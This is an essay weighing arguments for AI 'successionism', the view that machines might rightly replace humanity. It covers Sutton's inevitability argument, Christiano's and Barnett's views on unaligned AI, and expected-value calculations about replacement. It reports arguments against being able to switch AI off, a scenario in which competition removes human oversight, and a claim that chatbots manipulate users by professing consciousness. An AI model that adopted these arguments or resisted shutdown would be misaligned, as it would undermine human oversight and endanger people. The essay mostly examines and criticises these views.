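Evolution undermines the belief that nature was aiming to produce humans. The philosopher Nick Land, who developed an older form of accelerationism in the 1990s, emphasizes this point. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) reports on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who presents accelerationism as an attack on human narcissism. People may be narcissistic about their place in nature, but correcting that mistake removes only one bad reason for wanting humanity to last. They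 would still have ordinary reasons, such as wanting their grandchildren to live.

### An evolutionary argument for keeping humans

People who want to keep humanity can appeal to evolution too. Their argument relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If we observe something at a random point in its existence, there is an even chance that it is still in the first half, so something that has lasted *t* years has a 50% chance of lasting at least another *t*. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so it has an even chance of lasting at least another 300,000 years, while a machine civilisation that has survived without humans for ten years has an even chance of lasting at least ten more. So a person who wants intelligence to flourish for as long as possible, in any form, should still prefer humans.

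An example about ants supports the same conclusion. If every ant were replaced by a new kind that was as clever as a pigeon but had no instinct to dig nests or feed its young, the new ants would soon die out. A pigeon's intelligence is not enough to work out what ordinary ants do without thinking. Machines might also lack some trait that long survival requires, without either them or us knowing what it is.

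The arithmetic is weaker than it looks because the rule applies only if age is all we know. Bacteria have existed for billions of years, but that doesn't mean we should leave the planet to them. Humans have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, so nearly all of our record comes from a time when we could not have destroyed ourselves that way. Machines would also start with everything we had learned, and could spread copies of themselves over several planets.

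The ant example assumes that the necessary instincts are missing, so it shows that intelligence might not be enough, but not that machines would lack what they need. I think it gives at most a reason not to let humans disappear while their successors are untested, since nobody would be left to recover if the successors failed. That reason would weaken if machines lived independently for thousands of years.

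### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton gives Patel a four-step argument that succession will happen whether or not anyone wants it:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
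4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He gives no date for this in his argument, but BetaKit reports that he had earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

Many people who fear this outcome accept step 4. The talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* cites Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that machines would take control, and asks how humans could keep power over systems more intelligent than they are. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes how competition could cause this change. If a company's AI systems do everything better than people, human managers only slow the company down, and its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. The lecturer presents this as a future to avoid.

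Step 4 still need not always hold, and Moravec himself described an exception in 1994. He predicted that around the middle of the 21st century, robot companies far cleverer than humans would support the whole human population in comfortable retirement. Humans would keep the vote, tax the companies and write laws directly into the companies' software. Whether or not this would work, it shows that power depends partly on what the more intelligent party wants and on who wrote the rules.

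Aguirre disputes earlier steps in the argument, 1 and 3. He calls the supposed inevitability of AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Humanity has restricted nuclear technology, space weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans without first agreeing on how to run the world. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he thinks governments could cap the computing power used for AI and verify compliance. People could then have powerful AI tools without systems that combine all three traits.

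Sutton could answer that a limit has to hold every year, because succession has to happen only once. If the chance of somebody breaking the limit is 1% a year, the chance that somebody breaks it within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and within five centuries it is over 99%. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises that the limit will hold forever. But the yearly risk need not stay constant, and a century gives people a long time to influence what the successors are like. Aguirre leaves open whether humanity might later decide to build more powerful systems, once it knows how to do so safely.

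### From what will happen to what we should welcome

Even if Sutton's four steps are all correct, it doesn't follow that we should welcome the outcome. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". He told an audience in Shanghai the same thing in September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). But everyone's death is inevitable, and we don't infer that death is good or that we should bring it forward. If something is certain to happen, we have a reason not to waste effort on preventing it, but how we should feel about it depends on what it is.

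The claim that succession is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with urging people to help bring it about. Our help is pointless unless it changes when succession comes or what form it takes, and then we are responsible for that change. An essay by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues, quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, says that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it, so even on their account people can choose to wait.

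Sutton admits that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel responds that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, however natural it is for one generation to follow another. Sutton replies that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that he is therefore open to change. Patel answers that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning.

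Sutton then says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, in which the most intelligent agents gain power over time whether or not anyone agrees. He also says that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway. That may be true, but people who regret having so little influence have no reason to give up what they have.

### The comparison with children

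Minsky ends his 1994 article by saying that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He borrows the idea from Moravec, who called future machines "mind children" and described them as ourselves in a more potent form. Minsky expects us to replace worn-out organs first and eventually every part of the brain, so he sees little point in dividing the future into "us" and "them". For people who replace their brains this way, the machines would be more like their own later selves than like offspring, so the comparison to children matters more for machines that did not begin as people.

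Comparing AI successors to children is appealing because good parents want their children to outdo them and do not try to control them for life. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reprints parts of a press article, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 discussion that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

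Parents who let their children grow up are not agreeing to be replaced. Children inherit when their parents die, and nobody thinks the parents should die sooner to make room. People have no off button, but we restrain those who try to kill others. When an interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, but a parent whose child was trying to kill people would be thinking about the victims, not their DNA.

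Human children are also born with a nature we know. They need affection, can usually learn to feel sympathy, and depend on the people around them as they grow up. Rubin doubts that machines would share the moral constraints that suit our biology, and suggests that "prey" could describe us better than "parent". His point is that calling machines our children gives us no evidence that they would be friendly, though he has no evidence that they would be hostile.

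People who build machines can make choices that parents can't. Minsky asks what our "mind children" should know, how many we should make and who should decide what they are like. Patel thinks we can do as parents do and give AI sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without dictating what it does with its life. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach, but not knowing which values to give machines would be a poor reason to hand them the future.

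Moravec did not consistently treat machines as children in the moral sense. In his 1994 talk he said there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage without a vote, because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

Most people also have, or hope for, human children. A small number of companies would build the machines, but everyone's descendants would have to make way for them, so the comparison of AIs to children is much less attractive to a family with no part in the project. Sutton tells Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to fear. If so, kinship cannot oblige us to make way, because we could choose not to see AIs as kin.

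### Who holds these views

Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the Worthy Successor symposium that Vox described, which took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did staff of think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella had already held a gathering in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society.

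A biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company, by contrast, said he did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. That reasoning implies that a library on an empty planet would preserve the human spirit nearly as well.

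Vox calls the view highly influential. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold it but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Neither gives a number, and counting everyone who likes e/acc would overstate how many people hold the view. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but his manifesto says that humans will always be the masters of technology, while successionists expect the opposite.

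It is also doubtful that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants machines to replace humans. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 post in which he guessed that humans would either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He called a merger probably our best-case scenario. Truthdig argues that a merger would also end our species, which is true if everyone gave up their biology, but a person can hope to merge with machines without wanting to be replaced by them.

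Newer reporting concerns a more limited transfer of power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* discusses an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei, who runs the company, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Even if the report is accurate, humans would go on living after the handoff it describes.

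### Why the ideas might spread

Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionist views will spread because they relieve an uncomfortable tension. Many people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end badly for humanity, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will surpass human achievements, dread catastrophe, and have grown up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this at once, because it lets them see themselves as heroes, history as on their side, and the future as good.

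Kulveit argues that such an ideology can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it, because people recombine popular ideas, such as guilt about what humans have done to nature or the hope of extending moral concern to new groups, and repeat the combinations that ease the tension. He expects the pressure to be greatest among those closest to developing advanced AI. He also thinks chatbots may spread these ideas, because some get users to help them by claiming to be conscious. His evidence is mostly quotations that fit the pattern, which shows that the ideas exist but not that people accept them because they ease tension.

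None of this refutes successionism. People can believe a true thing because it comforts them, and Kulveit says he is explaining why the ideas spread, whether or not they are true. One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and added that somebody could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit adds some direct objections in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treating this as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

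How a belief originated can still affect how much weight we give to its popularity. If AI researchers would be equally likely to find succession attractive whether or not it was a good idea, the fact that some do is no evidence either way. The same test applies to opponents of succession. Natural selection has given humans a strong wish to survive and to see their children survive, and we would have that wish even if our successors deserved the planet more.

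## What would make a successor worth having

Two properties of a machine could matter when we decide whether to leave the future to it. It might be a moral patient, meaning that it would be wrong to hurt it. It might also want things we would be glad to see happen, which could make it good to have in charge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano separated these properties in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. (An unaligned AI pursues goals other than doing what the people it works for want.) He thought the long-run future would depend mostly on what the AI wants.

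Whether a being's welfare matters morally is separate from whether it would use power well. A tyrant feels pain, so it is wrong to torture him, but nobody should give him an army. An unconscious machine that ran hospitals well and protected every creature able to suffer would be a good ruler, even though nobody could do anything for the machine's sake.

Christiano worried that compassionate people might start by arguing that we should care about the welfare of AIs and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. Companies could make this confusion worse by training AIs to seem as sympathetic as possible. He also thought that comparing AIs to children was no more accurate than comparing them to corporations. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising some descendant of profit, rather than mechanical offspring that make strange new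 art.

His standard for a "good successor" is demanding. We should prefer giving it control of the world over taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. A successor worth 0.8 would not qualify, even though it would be much better than extinction.

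### Capability, intelligence and survival

Faggella, who organised the Worthy Successor symposium, describes such a being as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity" (quoted in Sutner, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities.

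The unconscious paperclip maker shows that a successor can be more capable than we are and very good at surviving without being worth having. It defeats humanity and spreads through the galaxy, but because it feels nothing, its success does nobody any good. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, mentions another machine of this kind, a superintelligence that gives everyone cancer because that is the fastest way to find a cure. Capability and intelligence help an agent get what it wants, so they make a future better only if the agent wants the right things or has a life worth living.

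Faggella could reply that capable minds can have better lives. A person can enjoy a novel and a mouse can't, so a mind far beyond ours might enjoy things we cannot imagine. That is a reason to value capability in a being that already has experiences, but it doesn't show that capability produces experience.

In the extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes the aim of advanced AI differently, as an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Nobody who understood the paperclip maker would gladly give it that role. But this description doesn't tell us what to look for, because it doesn't define "wise". People might also gladly choose a machine that had only learned to charm them.

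Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would be more comfortable with AI successors if they were conscious, were clearly many distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He says it would be a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever.

### A future that nobody experiences

Some philosophers think that knowledge, virtue, skill and friendship can improve a life whether or not the person living it feels anything. If they are right, unconscious successors could have good lives. Erler tests this idea by asking whether you would want many extra years of life if you had to spend them as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might gain encyclopaedic knowledge, become a brilliant pianist or finish an ambitious novel that neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read. Erler thinks few of us would want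 to live like that.

Erler also imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, keep advancing science, ethics and culture with no conscious observer to notice. He doubts that this world would have much value.

The sleepwalker case alone is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that we wouldn't want such a life, but perhaps only because we would lose the consciousness we have now. In the AlphaZero world, nobody has lost anything, and its achievements still seem pointless. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable in itself may disagree, but they would have to accept that a library that keeps expanding and correcting itself on a dead planet makes the universe better.

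Other philosophers think a being can deserve moral consideration without being conscious. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes a family of views on which the right kind of agency, with desires, goals and interests, can be enough. These views have a practical advantage, because we might know that an AI has desires well before we know whether it feels anything.

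The simplest version of this view implies that turning the galaxy into paperclips would be good for the paperclip maker, perhaps enormously good, because it would achieve the maker's goal. Defenders can avoid this conclusion by requiring a richer kind of agency, such as the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They then have to explain why reflection makes a being's goals matter if it has no experience of reaching them or failing.

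### The evidence on conscious machines

As of 2026, there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in a machine. An AI's statements about itself are weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of talk about feelings. A model would probably talk the same way whether or not it had any. People who estimate how likely AIs are to be conscious therefore rely mainly on theories of consciousness and on comparisons with animals.

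In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both species are conscious and the flatworm was not, consciousness evolved at least twice, in brains with very different structures. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a mind makes it available to many of its processes at once, and a machine could do this.

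Stewart's *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024; journal publication 2025) is much less favourable to machines. He argues that we feel fear and love with our whole bodies, through a central nervous system that has to grow and that nobody can manufacture or simulate. He infers that machines will never have such feelings, though he allows that they might become conscious in some other way. He describes the racing heart and widening pupils of human fear accurately, but this doesn't show that every possible feeling requires bodily responses like these.

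A commenter called Rohin, replying to Barnett, gives a reason to doubt that AIs would feel pleasure or pain, and it doesn't depend on biology. An animal has to learn and think with the same brain, so pain and pleasure may have evolved to help it learn while it acts. In the usual method of training AI, a separate process scores the system's output and adjusts the numbers that make up the system. The system never receives the score, so it is hard to see how it could feel the score as pleasure or pain. Rohin gives about a 20% chance that feeling evolved to solve a problem AIs don't have, but calls the number very made up.

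The theories allow a wide range of estimates. Someone might be 85% confident that consciousness requires biology, and think that if it doesn't, there is an 80% chance that advanced machines will be conscious. Their overall estimate would be 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%, which most people would call sceptical.

### When the total view favours the gamble

In the example used to test Shiller's argument, the same resources could support 10 billion humans at welfare 50 or 50 billion artificial people at welfare 90. Let *p* be the chance that the artificial people are conscious, and suppose their lives have no value if they are not conscious. The artificial future then has an expected welfare of *p* × 4,500 billion, compared with a certain 500 billion for the human future. On the total view, replacement is better if *p* is greater than 500 ÷ 4,500, or about 11%.

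So the sceptic whose estimate is 12% should replace humanity, because this raises expected welfare from 500 billion to 540 billion, even though there is an 88% chance that nobody will be left to feel anything. Many people will think a method that gives this result must be wrong, but the result also depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Replacement wins if the chance of consciousness exceeds |
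|---|---|
| The original example | 1 in 9 (11%) |
| Only 10 billion artificial people, still at 90 | 5 in 9 (56%) |
| 10<sup>18</sup> digital lives against 10<sup>14</sup> others, equally good | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
| A one-in-ten chance that conscious successors live at −90 | 5 in 36 (14%) |
| Value rises with the square root of total welfare | 1 in 3 (33%) |

The size of the successor population makes the greatest difference. If there would be as many successors as humans, the total view favors replacement only if the successors are more likely than not to be conscious. On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill report for a million years on Earth, it favors replacement even if the chance that they are conscious is just over one in 10,000. Someone who rejects replacement at those odds might therefore conclude that the total view gives too much weight to population size, and keep using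 expected-value reasoning for other decisions.

Expected-value reasoning is also partly the problem. It is easiest to defend when someone makes many separate bets, as an insurance company does with house fires, because the gains and losses roughly average out. Replacing humanity would be a single bet, and if the successors all had the same design, they would probably all be conscious or all be unconscious. The square-root rule in the table gives more weight to avoiding an empty future than to making a full one even fuller, and under that rule 12% is far too low.

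Even someone who accepts the total view and its treatment of risk would gain little by giving the successors all the resources. If we again set aside one per cent for humans, the expected total is 539.6 billion instead of 540 billion, assuming a 12% chance that the successors are conscious. We would give up less than a thousandth of the expected welfare and be certain that someone would be there to enjoy the future.

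We would also do better to find out whether the machines were conscious before replacing anyone. With a perfect test, we would choose the machines in the 12% of cases where they were conscious and keep humanity in the rest, for an expected total of 980 billion. The calculation shows how badly we can go wrong by applying expected-value reasoning to only two options when better ones are available, though it doesn't discredit such reasoning in general.

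The figure of 90 is also open to question. Another commenter on Barnett's essay asks what an AI's working life would feel like, since AIs might spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. Clever minds might not need pain, but fear and stress could still be useful to them. If conscious successors were usually miserable, a higher chance of consciousness would be a reason not to create them.

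### One mind in fifty billion bodies

Alexander's second condition is that there should be many distinct successors. He points out that millions of copies of a model like GPT already run at once, but that a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

On the total view, we can't say how valuable this civilisation is until we decide how many minds it contains. If the 50 billion artificial people share all their experiences, so that they form a single conscious mind with a welfare of 90, the total is 90, not 4,500 billion, and the human future is better by a factor of more than five billion. An enormous mind might have enormous welfare, but nobody knows how to measure that.

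Even if we gave the hive mind a very high score, it would lack friendship, generosity and forgiveness, which people value and which need at least two people. Their absence would not necessarily make the future worthless. A hive mind that understood the universe and delighted in it would still have a life, and even a very lonely person's life is not worthless. Individuality seems to make a future better without being essential to a good one.

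The case for many minds is stronger when we ask who should be in charge. When a person makes a terrible mistake, a friend may object or an opponent may expose it, but a hive mind would have to catch all its own mistakes. Distance would reduce this risk somewhat. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so the parts of an interstellar mind could not all share one stream of thought.

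### Happy minds that wonder about nothing

Alexander thinks that almost any powerful agent would develop some of what we admire in human culture. Even an AI built only to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make more of them. But AIs might not develop art or music. If people make art partly to impress one another, AIs with a different sense of individuality might never make any. Music could be a by-product of how human brains work, and training an AI hard for a single goal might remove such by-products.

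Successors might be conscious, separate and blissfully happy, but have no curiosity. Each of them might watch the same sunset forever and never get bored. According to hedonism, the view that welfare consists of pleasure, their lives would lack nothing, and on the total view a galaxy full of them would be extremely good. People who value discovery and achievement would be disappointed if the history of thought ended this way.

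The sunset watchers' world is almost the reverse of Erler's AlphaZero world, which has plenty of discoveries but no experience. The sunset watchers seem clearly better, because somebody benefits from their existence. That suggests consciousness is more basic than curiosity.

The sunset watchers would still be poor guardians of the future. They would never ask whether a distant planet was full of suffering animals, whether an asteroid was approaching or whether their own way of life was a mistake. Curiosity matters more for noticing such problems than for having a good life. In terms of Christiano's distinction, the sunset watchers are excellent candidates for moral concern but bad candidates for control.

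### Christiano's test with simulated civilisations

Many AI alignment researchers think that no unaligned AI would be a good successor. Christiano disagreed, and described a deliberately outlandish way to find one. We would simulate a planet like Earth and let evolution run, restarting if necessary, until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We would then show its members the real world and hand them control. Because they would live in computers, they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do and would be safe from ecological disaster.

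Suppose a thousand civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction from trying to build an aligned AI. If they all take the risk, about a hundred die out. If each instead hands its world to a simulated civilisation, every world stays inhabited, and each civilisation can hope that somebody elsewhere is simulating a civilisation like it and will give that one a world. Christiano compares this to a shuffle, in which everyone leaves one world and gets another.

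Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by keeping their own worlds and accepting others. If half of the thousand are selfish and the generous half hand over their worlds at random, the selfish end up with about 750 worlds and the generous with 250. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first. We give them control only if they would give control to a suitable simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. The generous then exchange worlds only with one another, while the selfish gain no extra worlds and still risk extinction.

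The condition has to refer to itself. A civilisation that would hand its world to anybody is a bad recipient, because it might pass the world on to a selfish civilisation. So we are looking for civilisations that would hand their world only to civilisations like themselves, and we must predict their choice without simulating everyone they would simulate in turn. The test fails if the simulated people realise they are in a simulation and pretend to be generous. Christiano suggests giving them a realistic sky and fossil record so that they believe they evolved naturally.

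He adds that we might be in such a test ourselves. If we are, being generous to our own simulated civilisation could be how we get out. Even people who care only about what their own actions bring about would then have a selfish reason to cooperate.

Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical, and it would mean creating whole populations who might suffer. He uses it to show that a being can be a good successor even if nobody designed it to obey us. If the simulated people came about the same way we did, it is hard to say why they would deserve the future less, and he doubts it would matter if their planets were 10% smaller than real ones.

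But the test measures only one virtue, since a civilisation could keep its bargains with others and still treat its own animals or its poor abominably. The argument is also much weaker for real AIs, which did not evolve over a long history among equals. Christiano himself would prefer an aligned AI, mainly because it would leave humanity free to decide later.

### Whether small differences in values ruin everything

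Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has long argued that value is fragile. Human values have many parts, he says, and some are so important that a future missing just one of them could be almost worthless. In one of his examples, a mind that shares every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. In another, a mind without concern for conscious experience fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody enjoys.

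Whether values are fragile depends on how their parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients and a successor provides 90% of each. If the ingredients add up, the future has 90% of the possible value. If they multiply, it has 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If one ingredient is missing and the other nine are perfect, adding gives 90% and multiplying gives zero. If the ingredients multiply, a successor would need about 99% of each to reach Christiano's standard of 90%.

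The cases so far suggest that human values do some of each. Taking away consciousness seems to remove all or nearly all of the value, as multiplying by zero would, but taking away music doesn't. A civilisation with love, science and kindness but no music would seem sad to some of us, but it would still be far better than a galaxy of paperclips. Yudkowsky can accept this because he claims only that some single losses, not all of them, would ruin the future.

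His argument is most worrying when a very powerful agent pursues its goals to the limit. A person with one strange value usually does little damage, because other people have different values and nobody controls very much. An agent that controls a galaxy and doesn't account for boredom in its plans can repeat that mistake everywhere. So how closely we should require successors to resemble us depends partly on how much power any one of them would have.

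### Whether unaligned AIs would do as well as humans

Barnett thinks people are too quick to assume that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worthless. He argues as a total utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total view. If AIs are conscious or have preferences that count, their satisfaction matters as much as ours. Making their preferences more like human ones would then do nothing by itself to increase the total. Barnett concludes that, from this point of view, the value of alignment is very uncertain and could well be close to zero. (He supports alignment work for another reason, which is that it would benefit the people alive now.)

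Barnett considers two ways in which aligned AIs might be better than unaligned ones. The first is that they might be more likely to be conscious. He answers that aligned and unaligned AIs would start with similar training, so there is no clear reason why only one kind should have feelings. Strange goals don't rule out feelings either. A man who wants a luxury watch has a fairly arbitrary goal, but getting the watch still makes him happy. A conscious AI that wants to make paperclips might get the same satisfaction from making them.

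Aligned AIs might also be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett replies that few humans do. People breed vast numbers of animals for food, and many prefer to preserve wild habitats even where animals suffer. He expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs would learn from human writing, so they would probably pick up many of our moral concepts, and they might even be more utilitarian than we are.

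In a good objection posted under the essay, a commenter called Ryan argues that most of the value in the future will come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, even if there are few of them. Suppose humans devote 1% of their resources to this, and each unit produces a thousand times as much welfare as it would in ordinary economic activity. That 1% would then produce 91% of all welfare, so it wouldn't matter much that most humans are selfish.

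Barnett answers that selfish beings can also aim directly at good experiences. He argues that an AI that makes itself ecstatic adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI ecstatic. Ryan replies that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, and there is a limit to how much ten billion humans can enjoy. He also doubts that AIs trained by current methods would want experiences for themselves at all, rather than certain outcomes in the world.

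Rohin, the commenter who doubted that AIs would feel pain, offers a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If all the human values get equal influence over an aligned future, yours get a thousandth of it. In the model, an unaligned AI also has a thousand sets of values, but they are drawn at random from the million. Yours have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them and would then get a thousandth of the influence, so their expected share is one in a million. The expected influence of your values is therefore a thousand times greater in the aligned future.

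Most of that factor comes from assuming that the AI's values are random. If training on human writing gave the AI a 50% chance of acquiring your values, their expected share would be one in two thousand, and aligned AI would be only twice as good. So the model shows why someone should want to preserve their values, but not how much an unaligned AI would change them.

Barnett objects that the same reasoning should make us afraid of our grandchildren. Each generation acquires somewhat different values, and utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Rohin agrees that it would be bad if later humans came to see glory only in war. But he worries less about future humans than about AIs because future humans will share more with him, including pleasure, pain and empathy. He thinks these help explain why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett mentions anecdotal signs that utilitarianism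 is more common among autistic people, whom others describe as feeling less of other people's emotions. But as Rohin says, a loose pattern among humans is a poor guide to minds that might have no such empathy.

Barnett and Rohin also mean different things by "unaligned". Barnett expects developers to push AIs hard to behave kindly, even if the AIs don't end up sharing human preferences exactly. Rohin says this sounds like fairly successful alignment. They might disagree much less if they were discussing the same kind of AI. Barnett shows that we can't call an AI future worthless just because its rulers don't share all our preferences. But he gives little reason to think it would be as good as a human one, since most of his points show only that it might be.

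### How much likeness is enough

Stewart thinks a successor would have to be very similar to us. He thinks only beings with a biological nervous system can be trusted to lead, because nobody who hasn't felt pain can fully understand how wrong it is to hurt someone. In his view, an AI that imitated empathy would be like a psychopath who had learned to fake it. It might act lovingly for years, then stop as soon as it calculated that another strategy would work better.

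He is right that kindness is unreliable if it is only a strategy, but that concerns motives, not nervous systems. A nervous system isn't enough to make a being ethical, since rats and slave traders have had them. It may not be necessary either, since people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to stab somebody.

Stewart also says that refusing to make way for better minds could look like "the most parochial selfishness". The charge is fair if we demand that successors share our tastes. Alexander points out that James Joyce's *Ulysses* would mean nothing to a caveman, and he is happy for future machines' art to mean nothing to us. It would be foolish to reject a civilisation because we disliked its music or could not follow its philosophy.

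Current human values may be a poor standard for a successor. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues that if AI locked in something close to them, the world would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. It argues for AIs that are willing to change their values in response to careful philosophical reasoning. Yudkowsky also thinks that most possible futures contain almost none of the available value. He wants the future to inherit human values in detail, including the ways humans criticise and improve their morals. On both views, a successor should be able to discover that its makers were wrong.

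We would still have to decide what values a successor should start reflecting from. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could reflect carefully for a million years and learn only how to make better paperclips. A successor needs some initial concern for other beings, or arguments about how to treat them will give it no reason to change. We can only choose its starting values by using the values we have now.

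We can judge successors by our own values without favouring our own species. To check for favouritism, we can apply the same standard to humans. Rohin's imagined descendants, who think it their duty to enslave their enemies, would fail it despite being human. A machine civilisation that was conscious, cared about suffering strangers and could admit its mistakes would come much closer to passing. The requirement that a successor consist of many separate individuals is harder to defend in this way, because every human who has thought about the question was a separate individual.

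## What would be lost if no humans remained

Suppose a machine civilisation is an ideal successor to humanity. Its members are conscious, care about suffering strangers and can admit their mistakes. Suppose too that humans die out alongside it because fewer people in each generation want children. Nobody pressures them, and the last human dies of old age a few centuries from now. Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad has happened, and their answers fall into the three families that Torres distinguishes: equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views.

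### Three views of a gentle ending

Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only in these ways, so nothing bad has happened in the gentle story, and the same would be true if only beetles remained. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going, because there is nothing bad about people freely deciding not to have children. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that whether an act is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably object to the principle behind it.

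Successors can still matter to an equivalence theorist because of how they affect the last humans. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks that knowing the world is about to end would cause a kind of despair that ordinary disasters do not. In most disasters, people can comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. The last humans could not say this, but they might truthfully comfort one another with the thought that good successors would live on.

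Further-loss theorists also have to consider what comes after humanity. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because, on his utilitarian view, it would prevent so much happiness. In the gentle story, machines enjoy that happiness instead. If they are happier than humans would have been with the same resources, Sidgwick's reasoning supports the refusal. Torres notes that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist in this way once "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*.

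Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them forbid killing, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children. Whether they would welcome successors depends on what they have against humans. The pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer, who never openly called for extinction, thought life was an endless cycle of need and boredom. If he was right, machines with desires would be caught in it too. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad, so it is always better never to exist. His argument applies to any being that can feel pain, whatever it is made of. Other pro-extinctionists point to particular miseries, such as the roughly 25,000 people who die every day from hunger and related illnesses, which would not count against successors that never go hungry.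 An environmentalist's view of machine successors would depend on how much land they used.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, with technologists who want intelligent machines to replace humans and would consider an empty planet a failure.

### The last one per cent

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone can test what somebody thinks the further loss is. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. If only deaths count, the step from 99% to 100% is about a hundredth as bad as the step from peace to 99%. Torres draws the equivalence view as a line that rises with the death toll and levels off once everyone is dead. For a further-loss theorist, the line jumps at that point. If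 survivors of the first war could recover and produce the 500 trillion future people that Sagan estimated, the step to 100% prevents about 63,000 times as many lives as the step to 99% ends.

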